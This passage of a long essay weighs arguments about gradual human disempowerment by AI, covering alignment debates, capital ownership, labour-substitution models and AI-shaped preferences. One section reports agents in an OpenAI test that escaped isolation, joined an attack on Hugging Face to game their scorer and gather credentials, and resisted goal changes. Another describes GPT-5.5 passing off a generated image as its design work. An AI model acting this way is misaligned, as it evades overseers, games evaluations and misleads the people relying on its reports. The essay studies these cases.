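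One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that one danger can be less likely than another and still deserve attention. If the rival outcomes had a 30% chance, Davidson's ratio would put the chance of total disempowerment at 3%, and few people would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing.

Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment research, each thinking more than 100 times faster than a person. If those systems were honest enough to make progress, each generation would align the next better. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows that they might chase good scores without helping or sabotaging the research, but thinks people would probably notice. This is partly why he would leave most work on the problem until it becomes visible.

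### Serving a person and serving an institution

Part of this dispute comes from the word "misaligned", which people use for different problems. The bank's lending system could seek power, for instance by hiding losses so that the directors never replace it. It could serve the directors imperfectly, by approving loans that look good in this quarter's figures but fail three years later. Or it could follow the bank's rules and profit targets exactly, even after the directors can no longer change them in practice. An engineer testing the system would find a fault in the first two cases but not in the third.

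In reply to Davidson in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit proposed an ordinary standard of alignment, under which an AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that meets this standard. The argument would require misalignment only if "aligned" meant something much more demanding, such as doing what humanity would want after learning more and thinking for longer.

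Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. If the American government's AI were loyal to the state in general, officials would end up approving whatever the AI proposed. If it were loyal to the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. His example of an institution outgrowing its master is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a great deal of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say.

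A reader objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, James II fled in 1688, and later monarchs knew what had happened to both. This is a good objection to the example, though some royal powers did fade through disuse. No monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since Queen Anne in 1708, although no law forbids refusing.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. The second question is easier to answer, because a state could keep everyone fed and safe while ignoring their wishes and taking every decision away from them. Davidson doesn't think handing decisions to well-aligned AI is necessarily bad.

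His question about officials is difficult because preventing one person from changing an AI system's goals may also make it harder for anyone to correct them. Many countries stop ministers from setting interest rates because a minister might cut them before an election. A country afraid of a coup would have a similar reason to build military AI that no president could redirect alone. A law could let a large majority of the legislature change the system's goals, which would guard against both a coup and goals that nobody can correct, as long as the legislators still understood what they were voting on.

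### Why the people in charge might not stop it

The co-author who had objected to Davidson's ratio found it easy to imagine leaders losing control. A leader might accept a bargain that brought a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the leader's AI would be free to pursue its own goals. Once some leaders had accepted, others would have to do the same to stay competitive. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair division. For example, if two countries slowed their military automation, the one ahead might want to keep its lead, while the other might insist on equality.

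Davidson replied that a leader with a solution to alignment could choose a successor AI that represented the leader's interests. The co-author then gave what he called his "true objection", that safe AI may perform much worse than unsafe AI. Even if researchers knew how to align a system, companies could decline to use the method because their competitors weren't using it.

This reply partly supports Davidson's view, since the catastrophe again involves misaligned AI. But it changes the remedy, because a better alignment method would help only if using it caused little competitive disadvantage or governments made everyone use it. Competition would then explain why the misaligned systems were running at all, and Davidson accepts that pressure to hand control to such systems is a real concern.

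He also tried to build the best case against his own position. In his scenario there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. Using slightly misaligned AI gives a large competitive advantage. The AI doesn't seek power, but it spends part of what it earns on things that no human values. People who profit from this adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that an AI that wants to make paperclips may have as good a claim to resources as anyone. Others invest sensibly but need the same AI to keep up. Eventually a competitive AI returns a tiny benefit to its owner and spends more than 99% of the proceeds on its own projects.

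The elites in this scenario have weak reasons to intervene, because they remain alive and comfortable. They also can't easily verify each other's promises. If a country wants its AI to check a rival's AI, the rival has to give the checking AI access to its code and training data. The rival refuses, because an unverified AI might pass on the rival's secrets.

Davidson then drops the assumption that the AI is misaligned. Companies know how to build truthful AI but find that customers prefer flattery, so they stop offering it on awkward subjects and convince themselves that nothing is missing. Governments prefer AI that justifies their policies. The few people who still want honest warnings hold less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose important votes. Davidson finds this more persuasive than he had expected but still thinks the danger is fairly small, because AI has to tell the truth where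 customers can check it, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also want truthful systems for themselves.

Kulveit's side could accept the point about employees and still worry. A truthful adviser helps only people who listen, and one reply to Davidson noted that political leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. Davidson's scenario therefore depends more on how often powerful people listen to AI than on what AI can tell them.

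### Whether owning capital preserves power

Kulveit also questioned whether ordinary investors could keep their share of an economy changing so quickly. He referred to a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which develops the comparison with the landed aristocracy that Duvenaud later used.

Millidge gives five reasons why human owners could lose their dominance as the landowners did:

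- The most valuable kind of capital can change, as it did from farmland to factories and railways.
- Investors can't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth comes from new firms, and some of those need little outside money.
- Owners can't capture all the value their capital creates. A landlord knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the difference.
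- Newcomers invest what they gain, so their share grows.
- Managers know much more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know more still.

The speed of the decline depends heavily on how much of the new wealth newcomers capture. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, newcomers receive 1% of the new wealth and existing owners share the rest in proportion to what they hold. After ten doublings, the original owners still have 95% of the wealth. If newcomers instead receive half of the new wealth each time, the original owners end up with less than 6%, but they are about 58 times richer because the economy has grown about a thousandfold. Millidge likewise expects people to live better while they lose relative power, over decades or even centuries.

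For this to disempower humanity, the newcomers have to be AI systems with money of their own. If they are people, wealth only moves from some humans to others. Millidge writes about independent AI agents, but he says there is little direct economic incentive to build them, because obedient ones are more useful. He expects some to appear anyway through mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. He proposes keeping long-term independent goals out of AI and letting people use obedient systems for almost everything else.

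On the forum LessWrong, readers of the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed about how noble families had fared. Some said that their heirs are still very rich, and others answered that this counts only the families that survived. More importantly, one reader argued that people would probably keep most of the capital if aligned AI could compete with any other kind. The reader added that the aristocrats would have done much better if the share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them had matched their share of capital.

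That reply is convincing against Millidge's main mechanism. Industrialists took the landowners' place because they wanted fortunes for themselves, and an obedient AI wouldn't want one. The reply is less convincing against his point about managers, since a shareholder may receive every dividend and still have no idea what the company is doing. But not understanding the company is less disempowering than losing the income.

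Obedient AI could still leave most people with very little. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the argument that if everyone had equally good AI investment advisers, all fortunes would grow at the same rate and today's distribution of wealth would stay roughly fixed. Inequality may even grow. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's evidence that large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones. Between 1980 and 2010, the biggest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

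People who own nothing would depend on the goodwill of those who do. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a locked-in ruling caste, whose members would have less reason to care about anyone else. People with savings would also be more vulnerable, because someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but in an economy without jobs they could be left with nothing. Davidson is therefore right that the case for power concentration is stronger than the case for total disempowerment, but power concentration would still leave most people vulnerable.

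### What AI agents wanted in 2026

Much of this dispute concerns how future AI will behave, but researchers have begun to look for power-seeking in current systems. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested seven leading models as administrators of a simulated computer system. They estimated that the models sought unnecessary power in 0% to about 5% of cases, depending on the model. The models showed more pronounced tendencies to satisfy the wording of a task while missing its purpose and to resist changes to their goals.

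A low rate is less reassuring for a system that handles thousands of tasks a day than for a single task. The resistance to new goals matters more for Davidson's argument, because he expects officials to correct an AI that drifts away from what they want.

A much more alarming case came from OpenAI's own testing in July 2026. About 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined their motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluator METR. Among 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, 97 showed an interest in how the test was scored or in reaching the scorer. Agents could have several motives,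 and 66 wanted shared resources or credentials and 21 wanted to help the other agents.

The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, so they could get a passing mark on tasks that many of them believed were impossible. They worried about a check on their methods that OpenAI hadn't installed. Many knew the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues relied on AI to sort the motives and had little time to check the results. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced them.

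These agents were taking a test, not working for customers, so their behaviour is indirect evidence about AI in a bank or ministry. It fits Christiano's account of misleading targets very well, because the agents put enormous effort into the score and little into what the score was meant to measure. His account of influence-seeking fits only in part. The agents gathered access and credentials because these might help, but most didn't appear to want power for its own sake or to plan on keeping it after the test.

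That distinction may not make people safer for long, because a group of agents that gains power in order to get better scores could be as hard to stop as one that wants power from the start. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was struck by how many agents took part, how willing they were to sacrifice their own scores for the group, and how interested they were in raising the group's general abilities. But her scenario requires later agents to hide inside an AI company for a long time and win over newer models, and the agents in July weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

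### What is left without influence-seeking

The evidence doesn't settle whether future AI will seek influence, but the first part of Christiano's 2019 story, about measurable targets, barely depends on it. The system that lengthens the burglary form doesn't have to seek power; it only has to be rewarded for fewer reports. Without influence-seeking, repair would be easier, because the system would have no reason to resist an engineer who changed its target. But people would still have to discover that the target was wrong. If the system scored better when they didn't, it might learn to hide the problem, which would make it hard to distinguish serving a user imperfectly from seeking power.

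The second part of his story, about influence-seeking systems, no longer has a cause. The remaining danger is that many automated systems fail together in a crisis. This resembles the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and the argument for it has the same gap.

Critch's production web doesn't need influence-seeking either, but it needs one of the other two faults. In Christiano's view, its AI managers serve their directors imperfectly. Critch could reply, using Kulveit's distinction, that an AI chief executive could faithfully serve the company, by pursuing growth and market share, without serving the shareholders. This would explain how a well-built machine could use up resources that its owners need, but not why the shareholders, who can normally replace the board, let the company keep those aims while they themselves ran out of water.

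Gradual disempowerment of most people requires only obedient AI, but disempowering everyone, including owners and rulers, requires a further assumption. AI could serve its users badly for a long time because better systems cost too much, or it could serve institutions that no living person can redirect. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Such systems would be Millidge's newcomers, but the argument would then no longer be limited to AI that simply does what its operator wants.

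These arguments are also connected in a way that Davidson's dilemma makes hard to see. One reader of his essay observed that people might survive fairly serious misalignment if the economy still couldn't run without them. A badly aligned AI in charge of a country would have to keep its farmers, engineers and doctors alive. If AI could do their work, the same degree of misalignment would be far more dangerous.

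## Whether AI must replace nearly all human labour

The gradual disempowerment argument also depends on how much of people's work AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI progress as incremental, but they expect it to eventually produce machines that outcompete people in "almost all societal functions", including making decisions, creating art and keeping people company. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the judgement to people. For example, a calculator does the arithmetic but a person has to know which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

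The slow argument reaches nearly the same end point as Bostrom's. It drops the assumption of a sudden jump but still assumes that AI will become better than people at nearly everything, so anyone who doubts that has a reason to doubt both arguments.

The premise concerns what AI will be able to do, not whether anyone has to build or use it, so on its own it is not determinist. A society can decline to use what it has built, as Austrians did in 1978 when they voted narrowly against switching on a finished nuclear power station. The premise becomes determinist if a writer adds that AI will reach this level whatever people decide, or that people will hand over every job as soon as AI can do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the handover. They mostly take the rise in capability for granted, although they would welcome a delay.

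### How easily AI can take a worker's place

Substitutability is how easily AI can take the place of human labour in production without loss of output. Economists describe it with a production function, a formula that links what goes into production to what comes out. A standard one is:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is AI capital (such as chips and the software they run) and L is human labour. The number a sets the weight of AI capital in production, and r sets how easily AI and labour can replace each other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). With an elasticity of 2, firms respond to a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of AI by using about 2% more AI per worker. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 0.5% more, because they can't easily replace the workers.

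If firms pay workers what their labour adds to output at the margin, labour's share of income is (1 − a)L^r divided by [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]. Suppose a is 0.4 and the economy starts with one unit of AI capital and one of labour, so that workers receive 60% of income. AI capital then grows to 100 units while labour stays at one.

| | Start | 100 units of AI, elasticity 0.5 | 100 units of AI, elasticity 2 |
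|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.66 | 21.2 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 99% | 13% |
| Total wages | 0.60 | 1.64 | 2.76 |

With the low elasticity, machines become abundant and workers become the scarce input, so workers receive almost all of the output. But even unlimited AI could not raise output above 1.67. With the high elasticity, AI substitutes for workers, output grows 21-fold, and labour's share falls to 13%.

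The workers with a 13% share still end up richer than those with a 99% share. Their total pay is 4.6 times what it was, compared with 2.7 times for the others. Their disempowerment is relative, not absolute, and the other 87% goes to whoever owns the AI capital. In this formula, more AI capital never lowers wages. Wages can fall only if AI takes over tasks that previously required people, which changes the formula.

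Historical estimates of how easily capital replaces labour may not hold for AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between the two, which might seem to favour workers. But they explain that this elasticity changes as machines improve relative to people, because firms give the machines additional tasks. An estimate from decades when no machine could write a loan report is therefore weak evidence of how easily AI will replace the people who write them.

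### Wages that rise and then collapse

Economists study this by dividing production into tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, even though people find it easy. Over time, machines become able to do tasks that need more computing. Korinek and Suh assume that tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

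Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. Cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable, but displaced workers also crowd into a shrinking set of human tasks. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later. Investment in more machines pushes wages up again, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

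- **Business as usual:** machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep up.
- **Full automation in 20 years:** wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do the last tasks. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- **Full automation in five years:** wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation, then slow progress:** wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

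With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the collapse leaves wages at a little over a third of their original level, and it doesn't require machines that can do everything. Their economy starts with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If that ratio stayed the same, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do about 82% of tasks, and its share of income would by then have fallen from 66% to 18%. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises these scenarios, warns more generally that wages may decline even if full automation never comes.

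If production needs a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages eventually collapse even under business as usual. In a simulation where such a resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years. But if AI also speeds up research, wages can recover and grow quickly. Korinek and Suh consider both effects plausible but don't model them together, so we can't tell from their model which effect would be stronger.

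The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about pay, but not about labour's share. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which doesn't have to. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and people keep some of the supplementary work. Nobody can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. That limit stays fixed while the economy grows, so labour's share falls towards zero.

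Restrepo still finds that workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI, work as people used to, and produce more than they were adding to the AI economy. A competitive economy would already have made any such improvement, so workers' combined wages can't be lower than they were before AGI.

This reasoning works only if people in the zone need nothing except their own skills. If they also need farmland and electricity, they have to outbid AI firms for both, and Duvenaud expects them to fail. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if resources are scarce, but he expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy as well. Wages can fall further in Korinek and Suh's model partly because workers there start out with machines to help them, and those machines are spread across more tasks as automation advances.

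Restrepo makes a large assumption about computing power. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers, on a 2023 estimate, at about 10^21. By those figures, the computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion would take another 16 to 23 doublings of computing power. That is a large increase, but computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007.

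At the end of his chapter, Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." This fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because Restrepo's workers are better paid than today's but have lost the implicit control that comes from being needed.

### The tasks that hold the rest back

Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, doubt that the economy will reach that point quickly. They call tasks "weak links" when the scarcest of them limits total output, however plentiful the others become. In their analysis of American data, most past growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of the later growth in private-sector productivity would not have happened.

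They then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. To find out which tasks machines had taken over in each year, they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call "heroic".

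According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), economists forecast small effects from AI and AI researchers forecast enormous ones largely because they disagree about weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links might bring the risks sooner even as they delay the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link.

The models also differ on what drives technological progress, a question that critics of determinism care about. In Korinek and Suh's main model and in Restrepo's, technology improves at a rate that nobody in the model chooses. This is the assumption of autonomy, but economists make it to keep the mathematics manageable, not because they think nobody could stop AI. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, progress comes from research, and firms automate a task only when a machine can do it more cheaply. Restrepo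 also separates what AI could do from what it would be worth using AI to do. None of these economists assumes that what AI can do is enough to determine how people will work.

### What AI could replace by late 2026

The Remote Labor Index is one of the more direct tests of whether AI can replace human workers. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. One client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, and another, a tree-care company, needs a one-minute animated advertisement. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with a professional's. The score is the percentage of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

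The best score on the index was 2.5% when it appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. An earlier count gave Fable 5 16.1%. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that American export controls had interrupted that test after 218 projects, and that the model would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

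Part of the increase came from giving the newer agents up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. They still failed on most projects, and some of their work was misleading. When asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used a separate image generator to produce an attractive picture. Anyone who judged the picture alone would have missed this. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human judges gave it about 6%. A company that relied on the AI judge to decide when to replace its designers would have replaced them far too early.

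Longer projects weren't harder for the agents. They took minutes to finish some work that takes a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music. AI may therefore replace labour unevenly, eliminating some jobs while apparently simpler ones survive.

Even a perfect score would not show that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, while much of a real job is working out what needs doing. Their organisation, Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. In February, AI had failed every task that one of Epoch's researchers gave it. The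 improvement is striking, but a report that meets 65% of the requirements may still be unpublishable.

AI can speed up one part of a job much more than the whole, as in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose study MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Weak links, the tasks AI doesn't speed up, could explain the gap. Suppose coding accounts for 36% of the cost of a release, the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing and approval, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. Then 180% more coding yields about 30% more releases, and unlimited coding would yield only 56% more. Narayanan and Kapoor interpret figures like these as evidence of slow adoption, but weak links could produce similar figures even if every company had already adopted AI.

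Payroll records suggest that AI affects young workers first. A Stanford team led by Erik Brynjolfsson analysed data from ADP, which handles pay for millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment among experienced workers held steady. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites this study as evidence of rising unemployment, but the study measured a relative fall in employment, and some of those young people may have found other work.

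The labour market as a whole had not collapsed. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so this is about 1% of the total for those six months, though some companies may prefer not to mention AI. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, found that the American data were stronger in October than two or three months earlier. Advertisements for remote jobs, which ought to be among the easiest for AI to take, rose by 33% in the third quarter. But Scripps News's *Remote jobs are booming again. Here's where the openings are* (2026) reports that most of them favoured experienced workers, which fits the payroll data. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study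 with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI, though OpenAI has an interest in that finding.

So the evidence supports rapid progress towards the capability that Kulveit and colleagues assume, and it shows almost none of the replacement.

### How much replacement would be enough

Economic models help to distinguish low wages from a lack of leverage. If machines could do 90% of tasks in Korinek and Suh's starting economy, about 44% of workers would be doing tasks that machines could also do. Output would fall by about 8% if those workers walked out, but to zero if everybody did, because nobody would be left to do the other 10% of tasks. People as a whole would still be indispensable, but most would earn very little, and an employer facing a strike could recruit from a large pool of workers with no better options.

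People could use that remaining power only by acting together. So the gradual disempowerment argument doesn't require AI to replace everyone, only enough people to make the rest easy to divide. Which people AI replaces matters even more than how many.

If labour's share of income fell sharply, the government would have to find another source of money long before AI replaced every worker. Irwin and colleagues use a formula in which the most a government can raise from labour is s/(1 + εs) of GDP, where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, the maximum falls from 46% of GDP to 18%. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use, to be passed while governments still have a reason to care about citizens. It would pay for schools and pensions, but it would also complete the government's move away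 from depending on workers.

They compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, and claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent much of the oil money on public jobs and subsidies. These two countries are a better example of relative disempowerment, because their citizens live far more comfortably than their grandparents did but have little say in who governs them.

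Armies need even fewer people. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, less than 1% of its workforce. A ruler who replaced them with machines would remove one of the most important groups able to refuse an order, while leaving almost every civilian job alone. Whether that would be enough depends on what the civilians did. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, the army's commanders would not fire on them, and the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored the rebels' orders, the central bank refused them money, and workers held a general strike. The coup collapsed within about four days.

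Poland's government did much better in December 1981, when it declared martial law against the Solidarity trade union. It had loyal troops and riot police, a working bureaucracy and thousands of arrests already planned. It broke the strikes and stayed in power for more than seven years. But it still needed miners and shipyard workers, and the economy never properly recovered. New strikes in 1988 helped push it into negotiations, and by then Moscow was no longer willing to rescue it. A government with automated soldiers and officials might hold out for longer, but the miners could still bargain with it as long as it needed their labour.

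Replacing people in a few important institutions could therefore be enough for a small group to take power and keep it for years, though this concentration of power might be reversible. To disempower people permanently, or to leave them unable to feed themselves, AI would have to do nearly all the work that keeps a society running, including mining, farming and repairing the machines. Replacing people in key institutions could come first and make this wider replacement harder to resist.

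### Jobs that stay human by choice

People may decide to reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". With enough of them, wages keep growing after machines can do everything.

They also simulate a government that slows automation to keep wages rising. In their 20-year scenario, the government doesn't need to act until about the fourteenth year. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output it could have had. That is an enormous loss if a neighbouring country refuses to do the same and spends the difference on weapons.

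Restrepo thinks even personal work is replaceable in principle. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI team knew them perfectly, and many people might not. But people sometimes pay for where a thing came from as well as for what it does, which is why a flawless copy of a Vermeer sells for a tiny fraction of the original's price. If parents want a human teacher because the teacher is human, more computing power won't supply one. However, such preferences can protect only the jobs that customers pay for directly.

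Protecting people's jobs doesn't necessarily protect their political influence. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so thousands of attendants still do it for them. The law has lasted because it costs drivers little and doesn't expose New Jersey to conquest by a more efficient rival. It gives the attendants wages but no power over the government. A few hundred senior judges have far more power over the government because they can rule against it.

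Those may also be the jobs that people find hardest to keep. Korinek and Suh point out that if AI became demonstrably fairer than human judges, leaving decisions to error-prone humans might come to seem untenable. A defendant facing ten years in prison would have good reason to ask for an AI judge. A legislature that refused would have to argue that a judge's ability to defy the government matters more than making fewer mistakes.

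## Whether AI-shaped preferences disable voting and markets as checks

Whether a country kept its human judges would depend partly on whether voters still wanted them. Elections and markets correct institutions because people compare what they get with what they want. They vote out parties that ignore them and stop buying from bakeries that sell bad bread. This works only if people's wants are partly independent of the institution they are judging. If a bakery could change people's taste in bread, its sales would no longer show that its bread was good.

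In the gradual disempowerment argument, votes and purchases are the main protection left to people whose work nobody needs. People could keep both and still lose control if AI changed what they wanted to vote for and buy.

### When wants move towards policy

A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose a government lets AI decide all benefit claims, while voters want it to decide none. Measured in claims out of every ten, policy starts at 10 and voters' preference at 0. In each round, elections move policy towards what voters want, closing a fraction A of the gap. Voters' preference also moves towards the policy, closing a fraction B of the gap, because they get used to it or AI systems persuade them to like it. Policy and preference meet at 10B/(A + B).

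| A (policy moves) | B (preference moves) | Gap after two rounds | Where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.3 |

Everyone ends up satisfied in all four cases, so we can't tell from approval how much of the movement came from the voters. The second and fourth rows have the same gap in every round. A pollster who asked only whether people were happy with the system would get the same answers whether the government had changed its position or the voters had changed theirs.

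An annual poll on how many claims AI should decide would show that the preference was changing but not why. Most Stockholm residents opposed a charge for driving into the city centre before it began in 2006, but within about five years around two-thirds supported it, having seen the queues shrink. The model represents this kind of learning the same way as manipulation, so a large B isn't always bad.

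The model also leaves out wants that keep returning whatever people hear, such as hunger. Suppose A and B are both 0.5, but preference also moves back towards 0 by 5% of its value each round. Policy and preference still reach 5 almost at once, then slowly fall towards 0. Policy takes about 30 rounds to fall to 2.5, which is 120 years if each round is a four-year term. A weak but permanent want therefore does eventually bring policy back towards 0, though perhaps too late for anyone now alive.

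Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse a related model in which writers adapt their style to an AI, and its developers may retrain it on what they write. If writers have no fixed preferences, they all end up with the same style, but if each gives equal weight to the AI's style and a preferred personal one, the differences between them shrink by half but never disappear. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which human preferences stay fixed, and Davidson and Kulveit disagree about that.

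### Do consumers shape culture, or does culture shape consumers?

Davidson thinks people with money will still decide what culture sells, but they may not choose well. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he expects people to protect themselves by copying those whose choices help them flourish. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, so fewer will imitate them. He also thinks that even an ideology that favoured human extinction would struggle to attract followers, because people have strong instincts against dying.

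Kulveit replied that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, whereas "culture is what the consumers are made of", so whoever produces most of the culture sets much of the demand for it. He thinks Elon Musk's wealth, for example, hasn't protected him from ideas that are bad for him. Kulveit says that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter, and through it what Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

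Davidson answered that such ideas have generally reduced Musk's influence, as his theory predicts, and that Musk remains exceptionally productive. He added that humans would own the AI systems that make culture. One of Kulveit's co-authors asked why, in that case, humans already produce clickbait. The owners might be shareholders in a company that competes for attention and never asks them what that culture should be like.

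Imitation works best when harm is easy to see and affects some people more than others. Smoking had both features, and the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to about 11%. Even so, people needed decades and a lot of statistics to act. A loss of political influence is much harder to spot by comparing neighbours. Someone who stops checking what the government does is no poorer than someone who still checks, and if everybody stops, nobody is left to copy. Davidson's argument is therefore convincing for addictive entertainment but weak for losses that everyone shares.

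One reader of Davidson's essay offered a different reason for hope. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to aristocratic privilege, because no writer who flattered aristocrats was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy for every side to produce. If groups that wanted to keep people in charge paid for only 1% of what AI produced, that 1% might still be entertaining enough to compete. But this would help only if people saw it, and that depends on the companies that choose what to show them.

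### What AI adds to advertising and schooling

Preferences have never been independent of institutions. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that if producers create the wants they satisfy, satisfying them doesn't prove that the production was worthwhile. Friedrich Hayek replied three years later that almost all wants beyond the most basic come from other people. Nobody is born wanting to read novels, but that doesn't make them worthless. Producers compete to influence consumers, and none of them can determine what people want.

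Schooling is a harder test, because a government can control all of it. East Germany's ruling party ran the schools and the main newspapers for 40 years. In the country's only free parliamentary election, in March 1990, the party's successor won about one vote in six. East Germans could compare their country with neighboring West Germany, and every day they saw evidence in their own shops against what they had learned at school.

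Anyone who answers this objection by saying AI is different has to explain why. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that earlier technologies, from the printing press to recommendation algorithms, changed how people took part in culture, while AI could replace them as participants. People work out what they value partly by arguing with friends and teachers. If AI companions and tutors fill those roles, human experience may have less influence on which values spread. Sahoo calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" because people judge a culture by preferences it has given them, and concludes that elections and boycotts aren't enough to check it.

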